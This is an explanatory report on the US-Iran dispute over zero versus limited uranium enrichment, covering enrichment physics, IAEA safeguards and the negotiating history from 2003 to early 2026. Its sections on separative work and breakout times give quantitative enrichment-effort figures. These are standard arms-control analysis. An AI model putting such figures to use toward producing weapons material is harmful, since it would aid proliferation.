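# Zero enrichment or limited enrichment: the central dispute in the Iran nuclear talks

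## Uranium enrichment and what the two demands mean

Iran and the United States disagree over whether Iran may enrich uranium on its own soil. The United States has at some times demanded that Iran run no enrichment plants, and at others accepted a small programme under inspection. Iran has refused to give up enrichment permanently. Two wars, one in June 2025 and another that began in February 2026, did not settle the dispute. In June 2026 the two governments signed a memorandum that gave them 60 days to agree on the nuclear programme and sanctions. That period ended in August without a deal, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026).

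### What enrichment does

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element that differ in weight. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and material, it is 99.3% uranium-238 and about 0.7% uranium-235. Uranium-235 is the useful isotope because even slow neutrons can split it, which keeps a chain reaction going. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to the few per cent that most power reactors need, or to the much higher level needed for a uranium bomb.

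Iran enriches uranium with gas centrifuges. A chemical plant first turns the uranium into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas when warmed, and operators feed the gas into cylinders that spin at very high speed. The heavier uranium-238 molecules concentrate slightly near the wall, so the gas near the axis holds a slightly higher proportion of uranium-235. Because one machine enriches the gas very little, operators connect many of them in a cascade, where each stage takes the richer gas from the stage before it and sends the poorer gas back. The cascade produces enriched uranium and a waste stream that still holds some uranium-235. The same kind of machine can enrich uranium for reactor fuel or for bombs, which is why the dispute is about enrichment itself and not only about weapons.

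Under the JCPOA, the 2015 deal between Iran and six powers, Iran could enrich uranium to 3.67%, which is enough for power-reactor fuel. The IAEA draws the line between low enriched and highly enriched uranium (HEU) at 20%, about the level used to fuel a research reactor in Tehran. Iran later enriched to 60%. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), no other country that renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has produced and accumulated such material. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%, but that figure is not a physical threshold. The IAEA classes all HEU as "direct use" material, meaning it could be made into an explosive without further enrichment, though a device made from less enriched HEU would need more uranium and weigh more.

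### Why most of the work comes early

Anyone who reads the percentages as distances will think 3.67% a long way from 90%. In effort it is well past halfway. The measure of effort is the separative work unit (SWU), and it rests on an idea that, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory*, the physicist Paul Dirac developed in 1941: a gas has a "value" that depends on how thoroughly someone has sorted its isotopes. For a gas in which uranium-235 makes up the fraction x, the value per kilogram is

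V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

where ln is the natural logarithm. V is zero for an even mixture and rises as the gas approaches purity in either isotope. The work that a plant does is the value it adds:

SWU = P·V(product) + W·V(waste) − F·V(feed)

P, W and F are the kilograms of uranium in the product, the waste and the feed, and each V is calculated from the uranium-235 fraction of that stream. No uranium disappears, so F = P + W, and the uranium-235 must balance in the same way. The result is in kilograms. This unit is practical because, as MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001) explains, separative work is proportional to the energy and capital that enrichment requires.

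Making 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90% from natural uranium (0.711%), with the waste at 0.3%, takes 218.2 kg of feed and leaves 217.2 kg of waste. The values are V(0.90) = 1.76, V(0.003) = 5.77 and V(0.00711) = 4.87. Multiplying each by its mass and subtracting the feed term gives 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or about 193 SWU. A plant that already has uranium enriched to 3.67% needs 26.6 kg of it and only 69 SWU to make the same 1 kg. The other 124 SWU, 64% of the total, went into producing that 3.67% reactor fuel.

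| Uranium in store | Amount needed for 1 kg at 90% | Work still to do | Share of work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 218 kg | 193 SWU | 0% |
| 3.67% | 26.6 kg | 69 SWU | 64% |
| 5% | 19.1 kg | 56 SWU | 71% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 18 SWU | 90% |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 4.5 SWU | 98% |

Most of the work of enriching natural uranium to 90% is done by the time it reaches 3.67%. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. To reach 3.67%, a plant has to remove about 810 of the other atoms, which leaves 7 in about 190 if it loses no uranium-235. To go from there to 90%, it has to remove only about 183 more. The exact shares depend on how much uranium-235 is left in the waste. Operators in a hurry can leave more of it in the waste during the last steps, which uses more feed but reduces the remaining work further.

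### Breakout and the covert route

Converting enrichment work into time requires a target amount of material. The IAEA uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive. For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kg of contained uranium-235, or 27.8 kg of uranium at 90%. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, rejects the common view that this is the least a bomb can contain. The figure allows for losses in manufacture and also determines how often inspectors must visit. For plutonium, the IAEA uses 8 kg and the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg. Moore notes that switching to the lower figure would roughly double the inspections needed, which an underfunded agency could hardly afford.

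Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb at its known sites. Analysts usually set that amount at one significant quantity. Breakout time depends on the state's uranium stockpile and the capacity of its centrifuges. A plant with a capacity of 5,000 separative work units (SWU) a year would need about thirteen months starting from natural uranium, about twenty weeks with 740 kg of 3.67% uranium in store, and nine days with 42 kg at 60%. These figures are idealised because operators would lose some time rearranging cascades. They also exclude the time needed to make a weapon from the uranium. The IAEA estimates that turning pure compounds of highly enriched uranium into finished metal parts would take another one to three weeks, assuming the state has already built and tested the rest of the weapon.

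A government could also make its bomb material at secret sites. Only part of the process would have to be secret. Iran could take uranium from a store known to inspectors and enrich it in an undisclosed hall. Starting with highly enriched uranium makes this far easier to hide because a much smaller plant is enough. Producing one significant quantity takes about 126 SWU from 60% enriched uranium, compared with about 5,400 from natural uranium.

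### What inspectors may do

The NPT obliges Iran to accept safeguards, the IAEA's checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Iran has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the ordinary kind, since 1974. Under such an agreement, the state declares its nuclear material and facilities and the agency verifies the declaration. According to the IAEA's overview of the system, inspectors compare the operator's books with the state's reports, measure the material, take swabs for traces of uranium, install seals and cameras, and check that a plant matches its declared design. On routine visits they may go only to the points in a facility where nuclear material should be. If the state's information proves inadequate, they can seek a special inspection under a separate procedure.

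These measures work fairly well at sites a state has declared, but they did not work for undeclared sites in Iraq and North Korea in the early 1990s. The IAEA's *Additional Protocol* recounts how that experience led the agency to draw up a further agreement, also called the Additional Protocol, in 1997. A state that applies it must report on its whole fuel cycle from mines to waste, on related research, and on the manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors may enter any building on a nuclear site, usually at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice if they are already there on another inspection. They may also take samples at places the state never declared, but the IAEA's board must approve sampling across a wide area.

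Ordinary safeguards mainly help detect breakout, while the Additional Protocol mainly helps detect the covert route. Under either, inspectors can raise the alarm but cannot physically stop a government from enriching, so a warning is useful only if it comes early enough for others to act. Iran signed the protocol in 2003 but never brought it into force. It applied the terms voluntarily during two periods, the second of which ended in February 2021. Since then, inspectors have had no access to the workshops where Iran makes and tests centrifuges. The IAEA says that without the protocol it cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

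### Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan

Natanz, south of Tehran, was the main enrichment centre, with a large production plant and a smaller pilot plant. In June 2025, it had about 16,000 centrifuges, of which 13,000 were running and enriching uranium to up to 5%, according to The National (2025). Fordow lies inside a mountain near Qom. Iran was building it in secret when the United States, Britain and France exposed it in 2009. It was much smaller, with about 2,000 centrifuges according to Geo News' *Overview of key nuclear facilities in Iran*, but most were an advanced model, and up to 350 were enriching uranium to 60%.

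Isfahan handled the steps before and after enrichment. Its conversion plant made the gas for the centrifuges, other plants there made fuel, and a tunnel complex held enriched uranium. Isfahan may also house a fourth enrichment plant. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025 and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but Israel's bombing began that morning. No inspector has seen it since, and Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

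The IAEA estimates that Iran held 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium just before that attack. Most of it was enriched to 5% or less, but 184.1 kg was enriched to up to 20% and 440.9 kg to up to 60%. The 60% material alone contained about ten significant quantities. Israel and the United States then destroyed or badly damaged the plants at Natanz and Fordow. As of November 2026, Iran had not let inspectors back into any of the bombed facilities, so nobody outside Iran can be certain how much of the uranium survives or where all of it is.

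### From a permanent ban to no limit

"Zero" and "limited" suggest a choice between two policies. Negotiators have a longer range in front of them.

| Arrangement | Enrichment inside Iran | What Iran keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban with dismantlement | None | Knowledge and trained staff |
| Permanent ban, equipment kept | None | The same, plus idle or stored centrifuges |
| Suspension | None for a set time | Machines, staff and any claimed right to resume |
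| Foreign or shared plant | None if the plant is abroad, some if it is in Iran | Depends on who runs the machines and who may learn how they work |
| Cap | Up to agreed limits on level, stockpile, machines and sites | A working industry of limited size |
| No cap | As much as Iran likes, at any level, under safeguards | Everything |

A demand for zero enrichment could mean any of the first three rows, or the fourth if the plant is outside Iran. A permanent ban with the centrifuges broken up and a three-year pause with them in storage both reduce output to zero on the day they start, but they have little else in common. Demands can also differ in which activities they cover. The UN Security Council resolutions that the IAEA applies to Iran require it to suspend all enrichment-related activities, including research and development. That covers more than switching off the centrifuges, but it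 is a suspension, whereas the United States has usually demanded a permanent end.

Iran's existing stock of enriched uranium is a separate issue. If Iran accepted a ban on enrichment but kept its 60% stock, that material would be 98% of the way to weapons grade, according to the table of separative work. If Iran instead accepted a 3.67% cap and shipped out or diluted its highly enriched uranium, its most enriched material would be 64% of the way. The limited deal is stricter by this measure, although under a real ban Iran would have no centrifuges to finish enriching the stock unless it had hidden some. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council has again said the enriched uranium will not go to another country under any deal.

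"Limited" is just as vague. A cap on enrichment level alone restricts little, because a plant ten times the size of the hypothetical one above could turn 740 kg of permitted 3.67% uranium into a significant quantity at 90% in two weeks. A cap on the stockpile limits the material available for further enrichment, and a cap on centrifuges slows the work. Limits on sites help inspectors more than they slow enrichment. Any of these limits may have a sunset, or expiry date, so a deal for limited enrichment could eventually leave it uncapped.

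The governments are not always clear about which arrangement they mean. In October 2026 Vice President JD Vance called for "meaningful" Iranian cuts. Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether he was backing away from zero enrichment in a final deal or describing preliminary steps towards ending the war. In November Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, ruled out suspending or reducing enrichment to reach an agreement, according to Sputnik's *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026). A year earlier, however, Iranian officials were saying that the country had stopped enriching because of the damage to Natanz and Fordow, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. If that is still true, Iran is not enriching uranium even though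 it refuses to agree to even a temporary halt, but the IAEA lacks the access it needs to check.

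## From a demand to stop to an accepted limit, 2003–2015

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed two nuclear sites that Iran had never declared to the IAEA. Britain, France and Germany took the matter up with Tehran, while the United States stayed out. According to the Arms Control Association's *Official Proposals on the Iranian Nuclear Issue, 2003-2013*, the Bush administration dismissed a proposal for wide-ranging talks that a former Swiss ambassador said Iran had made in May 2003. So the three European countries set the terms of the first agreements, which secured a pause in enrichment.

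### A voluntary suspension

The three foreign ministers visited Tehran on 21 October 2003 and left with a joint statement. According to the text in the UK Parliament's *Tehran Declaration* (2003), Iran "has decided voluntarily to suspend all uranium enrichment and reprocessing activities". (Reprocessing separates plutonium, the other bomb material, from used reactor fuel.) The ministers recognised Iran's right to the peaceful use of nuclear energy and said it could expect easier access to technology once it had resolved their concerns. The statement gives no end date for the suspension and does not mention a permanent halt. Iran considered the suspension revocable. "Any time we feel it is necessary, we will stop the suspension," a foreign ministry spokesman told reporters five days later, according to Dawn's *Iran suspends enrichment* (2003).

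The two sides soon disagreed over what counted as enrichment. In February 2004 Iran agreed to stop assembling centrifuges and making their parts, but it kept converting uranium into gas for them, and the agreement collapsed. The Paris Agreement of 15 November 2004 settled the question by listing what Iran would not do: make, import, assemble, test or run centrifuges, or produce anything at its conversion plant.

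The full text is in the IAEA's *Communication dated 26 November 2004 received from the Permanent Representatives of France* (2004). In it, the Europeans recognised the suspension as "a voluntary confidence building measure and not a legal obligation". Iran agreed to continue the suspension "while negotiations proceed" on a long-term agreement that would provide "objective guarantees" that the programme was exclusively peaceful.

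Nobody defined an objective guarantee. Iran took it to mean limits and inspections at a working plant. The Europeans wanted Iran to have no enrichment plants, and had said so openly. A press account in the archive of Global Policy Forum, a group that monitored the United Nations, quotes a European proposal of the same autumn that Iran "cease to develop or operate" plants able to make bomb material, including enrichment plants. By March 2005, the Mail & Guardian reported, the three European countries wanted an indefinite suspension as the guarantee itself. Both sides could sign the Paris text because it postponed their main disagreement.

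### The two offers of 2005

Iran made the first offer, on 23 March 2005, proposing to enrich uranium but keep the programme small and open to inspectors. The written terms did not specify a number of centrifuges, but Iranian diplomats spoke in the talks of a plant with about 3,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iranian Negotiators' Veiled Flexibility*. At the time, Iran had a pilot plant with 164 centrifuges and had planned a larger plant with more than 50,000.

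The Europeans replied on 5 August with a thirty-page framework, which the IAEA's *Communication dated 8 August 2005 received from the Resident Representatives of France* (2005) reproduces. They chiefly asked Iran for "a binding commitment not to pursue fuel cycle activities" other than building and running light-water power and research reactors.

| | Iran's proposal, March 2005 | European offer, August 2005 |
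|---|---|---|
| Enrichment in Iran | Low-enriched uranium only, on a scale to cover reactors' contingency needs, starting in phases | None |
| Reactor fuel | Iran turns all enriched uranium into fuel rods at once | Foreign suppliers, with a five-year reserve in a third country |
| Plutonium | No reprocessing | No reprocessing, used fuel sent abroad, and no heavy-water reactor at Arak |
| Inspection | Additional Protocol, with inspectors always present at the conversion and enrichment plants | Additional Protocol, with access to any site or person that inspectors think relevant |
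| Legal pledge | A permanent ban on nuclear weapons in Iranian law | A binding promise never to leave the NPT |
| Later changes | More enrichment as confidence grows | A ministerial review every ten years, with changes only if both sides agree |

The Europeans gave their reasons in a memorandum that the IAEA (2005) circulated to its board. They wrote that Iran wanted to resume making fissile material early "without a comprehensible explanation of the civilian use". This objection was reasonable, because Russia had formally committed to fuel the reactors it built in Iran for as long as they ran, so an Iranian plant had no obvious customer. European governments also held that ordinary safeguards could not give enough confidence that Iran was not pursuing a bomb.

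The plant's size was another worry. Lewis (2005), in *Iran Offer at Informal Steering Committee Meeting*, quotes Corey Hinderstein of the Institute for Science and International Security as saying that 3,000 centrifuges could make enough material for two or three bombs a year. That estimate looks high, because at about 5,400 SWU per significant quantity from natural uranium, each machine would have to deliver at least 3.6 SWU a year, and Iran's first-generation centrifuges later managed roughly one. At that rate the plant would have needed almost two years to produce one significant quantity. Hinderstein's stronger objection was that the plant was one building block of the planned 50,000 centrifuges, and running it would have taught Iranian engineers how to operate the rest.

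Iran justified making its own fuel by saying that it could not trust foreign suppliers. In *An Unnecessary Crisis*, Zarif (2005), then Iran's ambassador to the United Nations, pointed to cancelled reactor contracts and withheld nuclear material, and argued that imported fuel would leave the country's power stations dependent on suppliers' politics. He accused the Europeans of yielding to American pressure and replacing the "objective guarantees" agreed in Paris with a demand to end the programme. He was wrong that the European offer never mentioned objective guarantees, but the phrase appears only in the preamble. The operative paragraphs ask Iran to give up enrichment, so the substance of his complaint stands.

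It is unclear how far American pressure decided the outcome. Iran claimed that one of the three European countries had been willing to let the IAEA design limits for an Iranian plant, but the three could not agree. Years later an anonymous Western official told the Middle East research organisation MERIP that they were inclined to believe more American support for the European talks could have averted the crisis. Gary Samore, who coordinated arms control policy in Obama's White House until February 2013, was more sceptical but called it "one of the big unanswered questions".

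Four days before the European offer arrived, Iran announced that it would restart conversion at Isfahan but keep enrichment suspended, in a note the IAEA published as *Communication dated 1 August 2005 received from the Permanent Mission* (2005). It then called the offer an "insult on the Iranian nation", according to the Acronym Institute's *E3 Proposal to Iran, August 5, 2005* (2005). The talks ended at that point, and in early 2006 Iran also resumed enrichment.

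### The Security Council's demand

The IAEA's board found in September 2005 that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, and in February 2006 it reported the case to the UN Security Council. On 31 July the Council voted 14 to 1, with Qatar against, to adopt *Resolution 1696* (2006), which demanded that Iran "suspend all enrichment-related and reprocessing activities, including research and development". The Paris Agreement, which the Europeans had signed less than two years earlier, covered a similar list of activities but described the suspension as voluntary. The Council now stated that it was acting "to make mandatory the suspension required by the IAEA".

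In December 2006, Resolution 1737 repeated the demand in the words "shall without further delay suspend" and extended it to heavy-water projects. It also banned sensitive trade and froze assets. The Council kept the demand in Resolutions 1747 (2007), 1803 (2008) and 1929 (2010) while it widened the sanctions, and Resolution 1929 also barred Iran from starting to build any new enrichment plant. Iran denied that the Council could lawfully require any of this.

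The Council's literal demand was for a suspension, not zero enrichment. The United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment* (2006) announced that the Council would lift the measures if Iran suspended enrichment. China, Russia and the United States had joined the three Europeans in June 2006 in making the offer that accompanied the resolutions. The French ambassador, de La Sablière (2006), sent its text to the Council in *Letter dated 13 July 2006 from the Permanent Representative of France*. Under the heading "Review of moratorium", the six powers proposed to reconsider the moratorium once certain conditions were met, which could open the way for Iran to resume enrichment.

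Those conditions made the demand, in effect, a demand for zero enrichment. Iran first had to stop all enrichment for as long as the negotiations lasted, then conclude a long-term agreement that included the moratorium. After that, the IAEA had to confirm that Iran had resolved every outstanding question, including those about possible military work. It also had to be confirmed that there were no undeclared nuclear activities anywhere in the country, a finding the agency cannot reach quickly even with full cooperation. Finally, "international confidence" in the programme had to return. Iran fully controlled only the halt in enrichment. There was no test for confidence, so a government that never wanted Iran to enrich could keep that condition from being met by remaining unconvinced.

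Requiring Iran to suspend enrichment before talks added to the difficulty, because Iran would have given up its main bargaining asset at the start and the other side would then have had little reason to hurry. Iran had already accused the Europeans, in August 2005, of prolonging negotiations "for as long as it takes to make the cessation a fait accompli". The suspicion had some basis, since the Europeans had explicitly asked for cessation. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Allies Await Iran's Response to Nuclear Offer* described the 2006 package, too, as an attempt to get Tehran to forswear enrichment.

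On the other hand, Iran had lost other governments' confidence by concealing its work, and it refused the package in August 2006 because it required a suspension, so nobody learned whether the six would have honoured the review clause. In 2008 the six went a little further and offered to consider treating Iran like any other NPT member without nuclear weapons once confidence had returned. They also proposed a six-week "freeze-for-freeze", in which Iran would stop expanding its programme, they would seek no new sanctions, and preliminary talks could start while the existing centrifuges kept running. The proposal failed, but it was the first time the six had been willing to talk, even provisionally, while Iran enriched.

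### Washington gives way by stages

Barack Obama, who had promised to negotiate without preconditions, took office in January 2009, and the six powers turned their attention to how much uranium Iran was enriching and to what level. In June 2009 John Kerry, then chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, told the *Financial Times* that the Bush administration's insistence on no enrichment had been "ridiculous" and that Iran had a right to enrich for peaceful purposes. Four years later, as secretary of state, he denied that such a right existed.

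The new approach was first tried when Iran requested fuel for its research reactor in Tehran, which makes medical isotopes and was running short. The United States proposed a swap in which Iran would send out 1,200 kg of low-enriched uranium, Russia would enrich it to about 20%, and France would make it into 120 kg of reactor fuel. Iran would have given up about 80% of its stockpile, leaving some 300 kg, well short of the roughly 740 kg of reactor-grade uranium needed for one significant quantity. But it would not have had to stop any centrifuges. By the Council's standard, the swap solved nothing, because Iran could replenish its stockpile while the fuel was being made. Still, it would have gained time, and Iranian negotiators accepted it in principle in October 2009.

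Opposition in Tehran then sank the swap, and Iran began enriching uranium to 20% itself in February 2010. That May, Brazil and Turkey persuaded Iran to sign a version of the swap that affirmed a right to enrich. France, Russia and the United States rejected it on 9 June, the day the Security Council passed Resolution 1929. They objected mainly to the amount of enriched uranium and the level of enrichment, because the stockpile had grown since October and the text did not address the 20% production.

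Hillary Clinton, Obama's first secretary of state, said publicly what the swap had implied. She told the BBC in December 2010 that Iran could enrich uranium at some future date, once it had shown that it could do so responsibly and within its international obligations. In March 2011 she told a House committee that Iran could eventually enrich under strict conditions and IAEA inspection. Her position can be reconciled with the 2006 review clause, so it was less of a break than it sounded. But she was now describing enrichment in Iran as a possible outcome, while her predecessors had tried to prevent it.

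The offers of 2012 and early 2013 took the same approach. The six asked Iran to stop enriching to 20%, to send its uranium enriched to that level abroad, and to close the Fordow plant or, in the later version, suspend work there. Iran could keep enriching to lower levels in the meantime. Iran wanted the six to lift sanctions and recognise its right to enrich, and they would not say where the process was meant to end. One Iranian official whom MERIP interviewed in mid-2013 asked whether there would ever be an "end to this story".

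### Obama's message

Obama answered that question in private. Robert Einhorn, the State Department's adviser on non-proliferation until May 2013, said in an interview with Al-Monitor on 13 July 2014 that the United States had told Iran it was "prepared to accept a limited enrichment program". This acceptance depended on the rest of the deal being acceptable, and Iran would have to take verifiable steps to show that its programme was peaceful. "It was not a specific quid pro quo," Einhorn added, meaning that Iran did not have to give anything in return for the message itself.

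The date of the message is less clear. Einhorn says it came before the secret talks between the two countries in Oman began. Al-Monitor had earlier reported that Einhorn was in Oman with Deputy Secretary of State William Burns and two White House advisers just after a round of six-power talks that ended on 27 February 2013. The meetings Burns led with Iranian officials began in March, which would mean Iran had the message by about the start of that month. But two of the same Americans had already held an exploratory meeting with Iranians in Oman in July 2012. If Einhorn counts that meeting as the start of the talks, the message could be eight months older.

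An earlier statement by Einhorn suggests a later date. On 17 June 2013 he told MERIP that Washington had "made hints" that it could accept enrichment, "but we haven't been explicit about that yet". The message may have been vaguer than he later made it sound. More probably he was talking about the public negotiations, because he could hardly have described the Oman talks while they were still secret. Early 2013 is the best estimate, and 2012 is possible.

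### "A mutually defined enrichment programme"

Hassan Rouhani, who had led Iran's talks with the Europeans until 2005, won the presidency in June 2013. That October in Geneva, his negotiators asked the six whether they ultimately wanted the suspension in the Council's resolutions or enrichment within agreed limits. The six replied in the interim agreement of 24 November 2013, the Joint Plan of Action, which describes a final settlement with "a mutually defined enrichment programme with practical limits and transparency measures". The agreement also provides that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed, and that once the final deal has run its term, Iran's programme will be treated like that of any other NPT member without nuclear weapons.

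Within hours, the two sides gave opposite interpretations of the wording. Iran's foreign minister, by then Mohammad Javad Zarif, said that it secured the right to enrich. Kerry replied that "there is no inherent right to enrich" and that Iran could enrich only by mutual agreement. Russia's foreign minister agreed with Zarif's interpretation, as did Israel's, who disliked the result.

The agreement's wording allows both readings. It refers to a "right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, but covers enrichment in a separate sentence, as something for the parties to define together, which gives the United States a say over its size and duration. Kerry's reading is therefore closer on the legal point, but Zarif had won in practice, because agreeing to define an enrichment programme assumes that Iran will have one. Iran had also made a concession by no longer insisting that the six recognise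 its right to enrich before it would accept limits.

American officials defended the change mainly by comparing it with the alternatives they thought were achievable. Burns (2015), in *The Secret Talks That Led to the Negotiations With Iran*, agreed that "in a perfect world" Iran would have no enrichment and would dismantle its plants, but he feared a programme "unconstrained and uninspected". By then Iran had thousands of centrifuges, up from 164. He placed great value on inspection, and the interim deal let inspectors visit Natanz and Fordow daily and monitor the whole supply chain, from uranium mines to centrifuge stores.

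Einhorn's reason had more to do with bargaining. Washington had not accepted enrichment because doing so would be a large concession and politically awkward at home, and Iran had given no sign that it would accept real limits in return. But Iran would not accept such limits without knowing where they led. By June 2013, Samore and Einhorn had both concluded that small reciprocal steps were not working, and Einhorn favored telling the Iranians what the end state would be. Samore doubted that this would be enough, because he believed Iran wanted the ability to make a bomb and a comprehensive deal would require it to give that up.

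In October 2013, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN General Assembly that Iran must cease all enrichment. He cited the Security Council's resolutions in support, although they had demanded only a suspension. He called the November agreement a "historic mistake", and his intelligence minister, Yuval Steinitz, compared it to the failed nuclear negotiations with North Korea.

France's objections were narrower. At the previous round in Geneva, two weeks earlier, Foreign Minister Laurent Fabius had rejected the draft, mainly because of the heavy-water reactor at Arak and the stock of 20% uranium. He wanted tighter limits, and France signed once the text had changed.

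In Congress the disagreement was partly about sanctions. Burns pointed out that Iran's oil exports and the value of its currency had each fallen by half, and he counted that pressure among the reasons to negotiate when he did. Eric Cantor, the Republican majority leader in the House, sharply criticized the agreement, and senators of both parties saw the same pressure as a reason to threaten more sanctions. In December 2013 Robert Menendez and Mark Kirk introduced a bill that threatened further sanctions and made dismantling Iran's enrichment facilities a condition for lifting them. More than half the Senate eventually sponsored it. Obama promised a veto, and the bill never came to a vote.

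In the JCPOA of July 2015, the six powers and Iran defined the phrase with numerical limits, including the 3.67% cap on enrichment. The Security Council endorsed the deal, and its earlier resolutions lapsed on 16 January 2016, along with their demand that Iran suspend enrichment. But if a party to the deal complained that Iran was seriously in breach, the resolutions would return within 30 days unless the Council voted to prevent it, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

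## The return of the zero-enrichment demand, 2018–2026

The United States accepted the JCPOA's 3.67% enrichment cap for less than three years. On 8 May 2018 President Donald Trump withdrew from the deal and ordered US sanctions reinstated, although the IAEA reported that Iran was complying with the limits. Trump called the idea that Iran wanted only peaceful nuclear energy "a giant fiction". He also objected that the limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its armed allies in the region.

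### Pompeo's twelve demands

Two weeks later, in a speech at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo listed twelve demands that would replace the deal. The second was that Iran stop enriching uranium, never reprocess plutonium and close its heavy-water reactor. The third was that Iran give inspectors access to every site in the country. Most of the others had nothing to do with uranium: Iran was to stop developing missiles that could carry nuclear warheads, release detained foreigners, end its support for Hezbollah and withdraw its forces from Syria. In return, Pompeo offered to end sanctions and restore full diplomatic relations.

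Pompeo asked for more than the suspension the Security Council had demanded, and he offered no review clause or end date. Because he listed enrichment with eleven other demands, Iran's refusal is weak evidence about whether it would have traded enrichment alone for the same reward.

The administration first applied the new demand to an obscure part of the JCPOA. The deal required Iran to keep no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium, which it did partly by shipping the surplus abroad in exchange for natural uranium. On 3 May 2019 the State Department announced that it would penalise anyone who took part in such shipments, because it said Iran had to stop enriching. Iran could still have diluted the surplus or slowed its centrifuges, but it passed the 300 kg limit on 1 July and the 3.67% enrichment limit a week later. The White House responded that letting Iran enrich "at any level" had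 been a mistake, and called for a return to a "longstanding" standard of no enrichment for Iran. This overstated the earlier standard, which had been a suspension, and Washington had been hinting at something looser from 2010 onwards.

Joe Biden, who took office in January 2021, returned to the policy of accepting limited enrichment. His negotiators held indirect talks with Iran for a year and a half but failed to restore the JCPOA, including its 3.67% cap on enrichment. By then Iran was enriching to 60%, so returning to the cap would have been a far larger concession from Tehran than accepting it had been in 2015.

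### Ten weeks in spring 2025

After returning to office in January 2025, Trump restored his earlier sanctions campaign. In March he wrote to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, proposing talks with a 60-day limit. The Emirati political scientist Abdulkhaleq Abdullah said the letter demanded an end to all enrichment. Steve Witkoff, Trump's special envoy, first met Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, in Oman on 12 April. Between late March and early June, Trump, Witkoff, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the national security adviser, Michael Waltz, gave conflicting descriptions of the American position.

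| Date (2025) | Speaker and occasion | Position on enrichment in Iran |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March | Waltz, on CBS | "Full dismantlement" of the nuclear programme |
| 14 April | Witkoff, on Fox News | Iran has no need to enrich above 3.67%, and the talks will be largely about verification |
| 15 April | Witkoff, on X | Iran must "stop and eliminate" its enrichment |
| 23 April | Rubio, in a podcast interview | Iran may have nuclear power if it imports the fuel |
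| 4 May | Trump, on NBC | Only "total dismantlement", though he would listen to a case for civilian nuclear energy |
| 7 May | Trump, at the White House | He has not yet decided whether Iran may enrich |
| 9 May | Witkoff, to Breitbart | No enrichment programme ever again, and Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan dismantled |
| 18 May | Witkoff, on ABC | Not "even 1%" of an enrichment capability |
| 31 May | Written proposal, delivered through Oman | Some low-level enrichment for a period still to be set, according to Axios |
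| 2 June | Trump, on Truth Social | No enrichment of any kind |

On 14 April Witkoff spoke of verifying Iran's enrichment programme, which assumes that there would be one, so his remark is hard to dismiss as a slip about a number. His position was also close to Iran's offer. According to an Iranian news outlet, Araghchi's team had proposed in Oman to lower enrichment to 3.67% for a time, in exchange for frozen funds and permission to sell oil, and later to give up high-level enrichment permanently. For about a day, both sides were discussing the JCPOA's 3.67% limit, in public or in private.

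Trump's answer of 7 May suggests that the administration had not settled the matter even after Witkoff's correction. From 9 May, its public position was firmly zero enrichment. In mid-May, 52 of the 53 Republican senators and 177 House Republicans wrote to Trump asking for a deal that left Iran no capacity to enrich.

The written US proposal then contradicted Washington's public position by allowing some enrichment. It also included a regional consortium, through which Iran would share an enrichment plant with its neighbours. Axios reported the proposal's contents on 2 June, and within hours Trump wrote that under any agreement the United States would "not allow any enrichment of uranium". He may have been repudiating the proposal, or he may have meant the last stage of a deal that allowed some enrichment in its early years. Iranian negotiators had no way to tell whether the proposal or Trump's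 statement would bind the United States. Khamenei rejected the proposal on 4 June.

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, two days before a sixth round of talks was due, and on 22 June American aircraft struck Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. In September Britain, France and Germany used the JCPOA's snapback procedure to restore the earlier Security Council resolutions, including the demand that Iran suspend enrichment, though Iran denies that they had the power to do so.

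Until the bombing in June 2025, Washington's demand for zero enrichment meant asking Iran to switch off thousands of running centrifuges. Afterwards the centrifuges at the known plants had stopped, so in practice Washington was asking Iran to promise not to start enriching again.

### What Washington asked for in February 2026

Talks resumed on 6 February 2026, with Trump's son-in-law Jared Kushner joining Witkoff, and moved from Oman to Geneva. On 20 February Araghchi discussed that week's session in an interview with the American channel MS NOW. He said that "the U.S. side has not asked for zero enrichment" and that Iran had not offered to suspend enrichment, according to *US not seeking zero enrichment in talks, Iran's foreign minister says* (Heavey, 2026). He said the talks were about how to ensure that the programme, "including enrichment", stayed peaceful for ever. Iran, he said, would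 take technical and political steps to build confidence, and the United States would take some action on sanctions. He promised a draft within two or three days.

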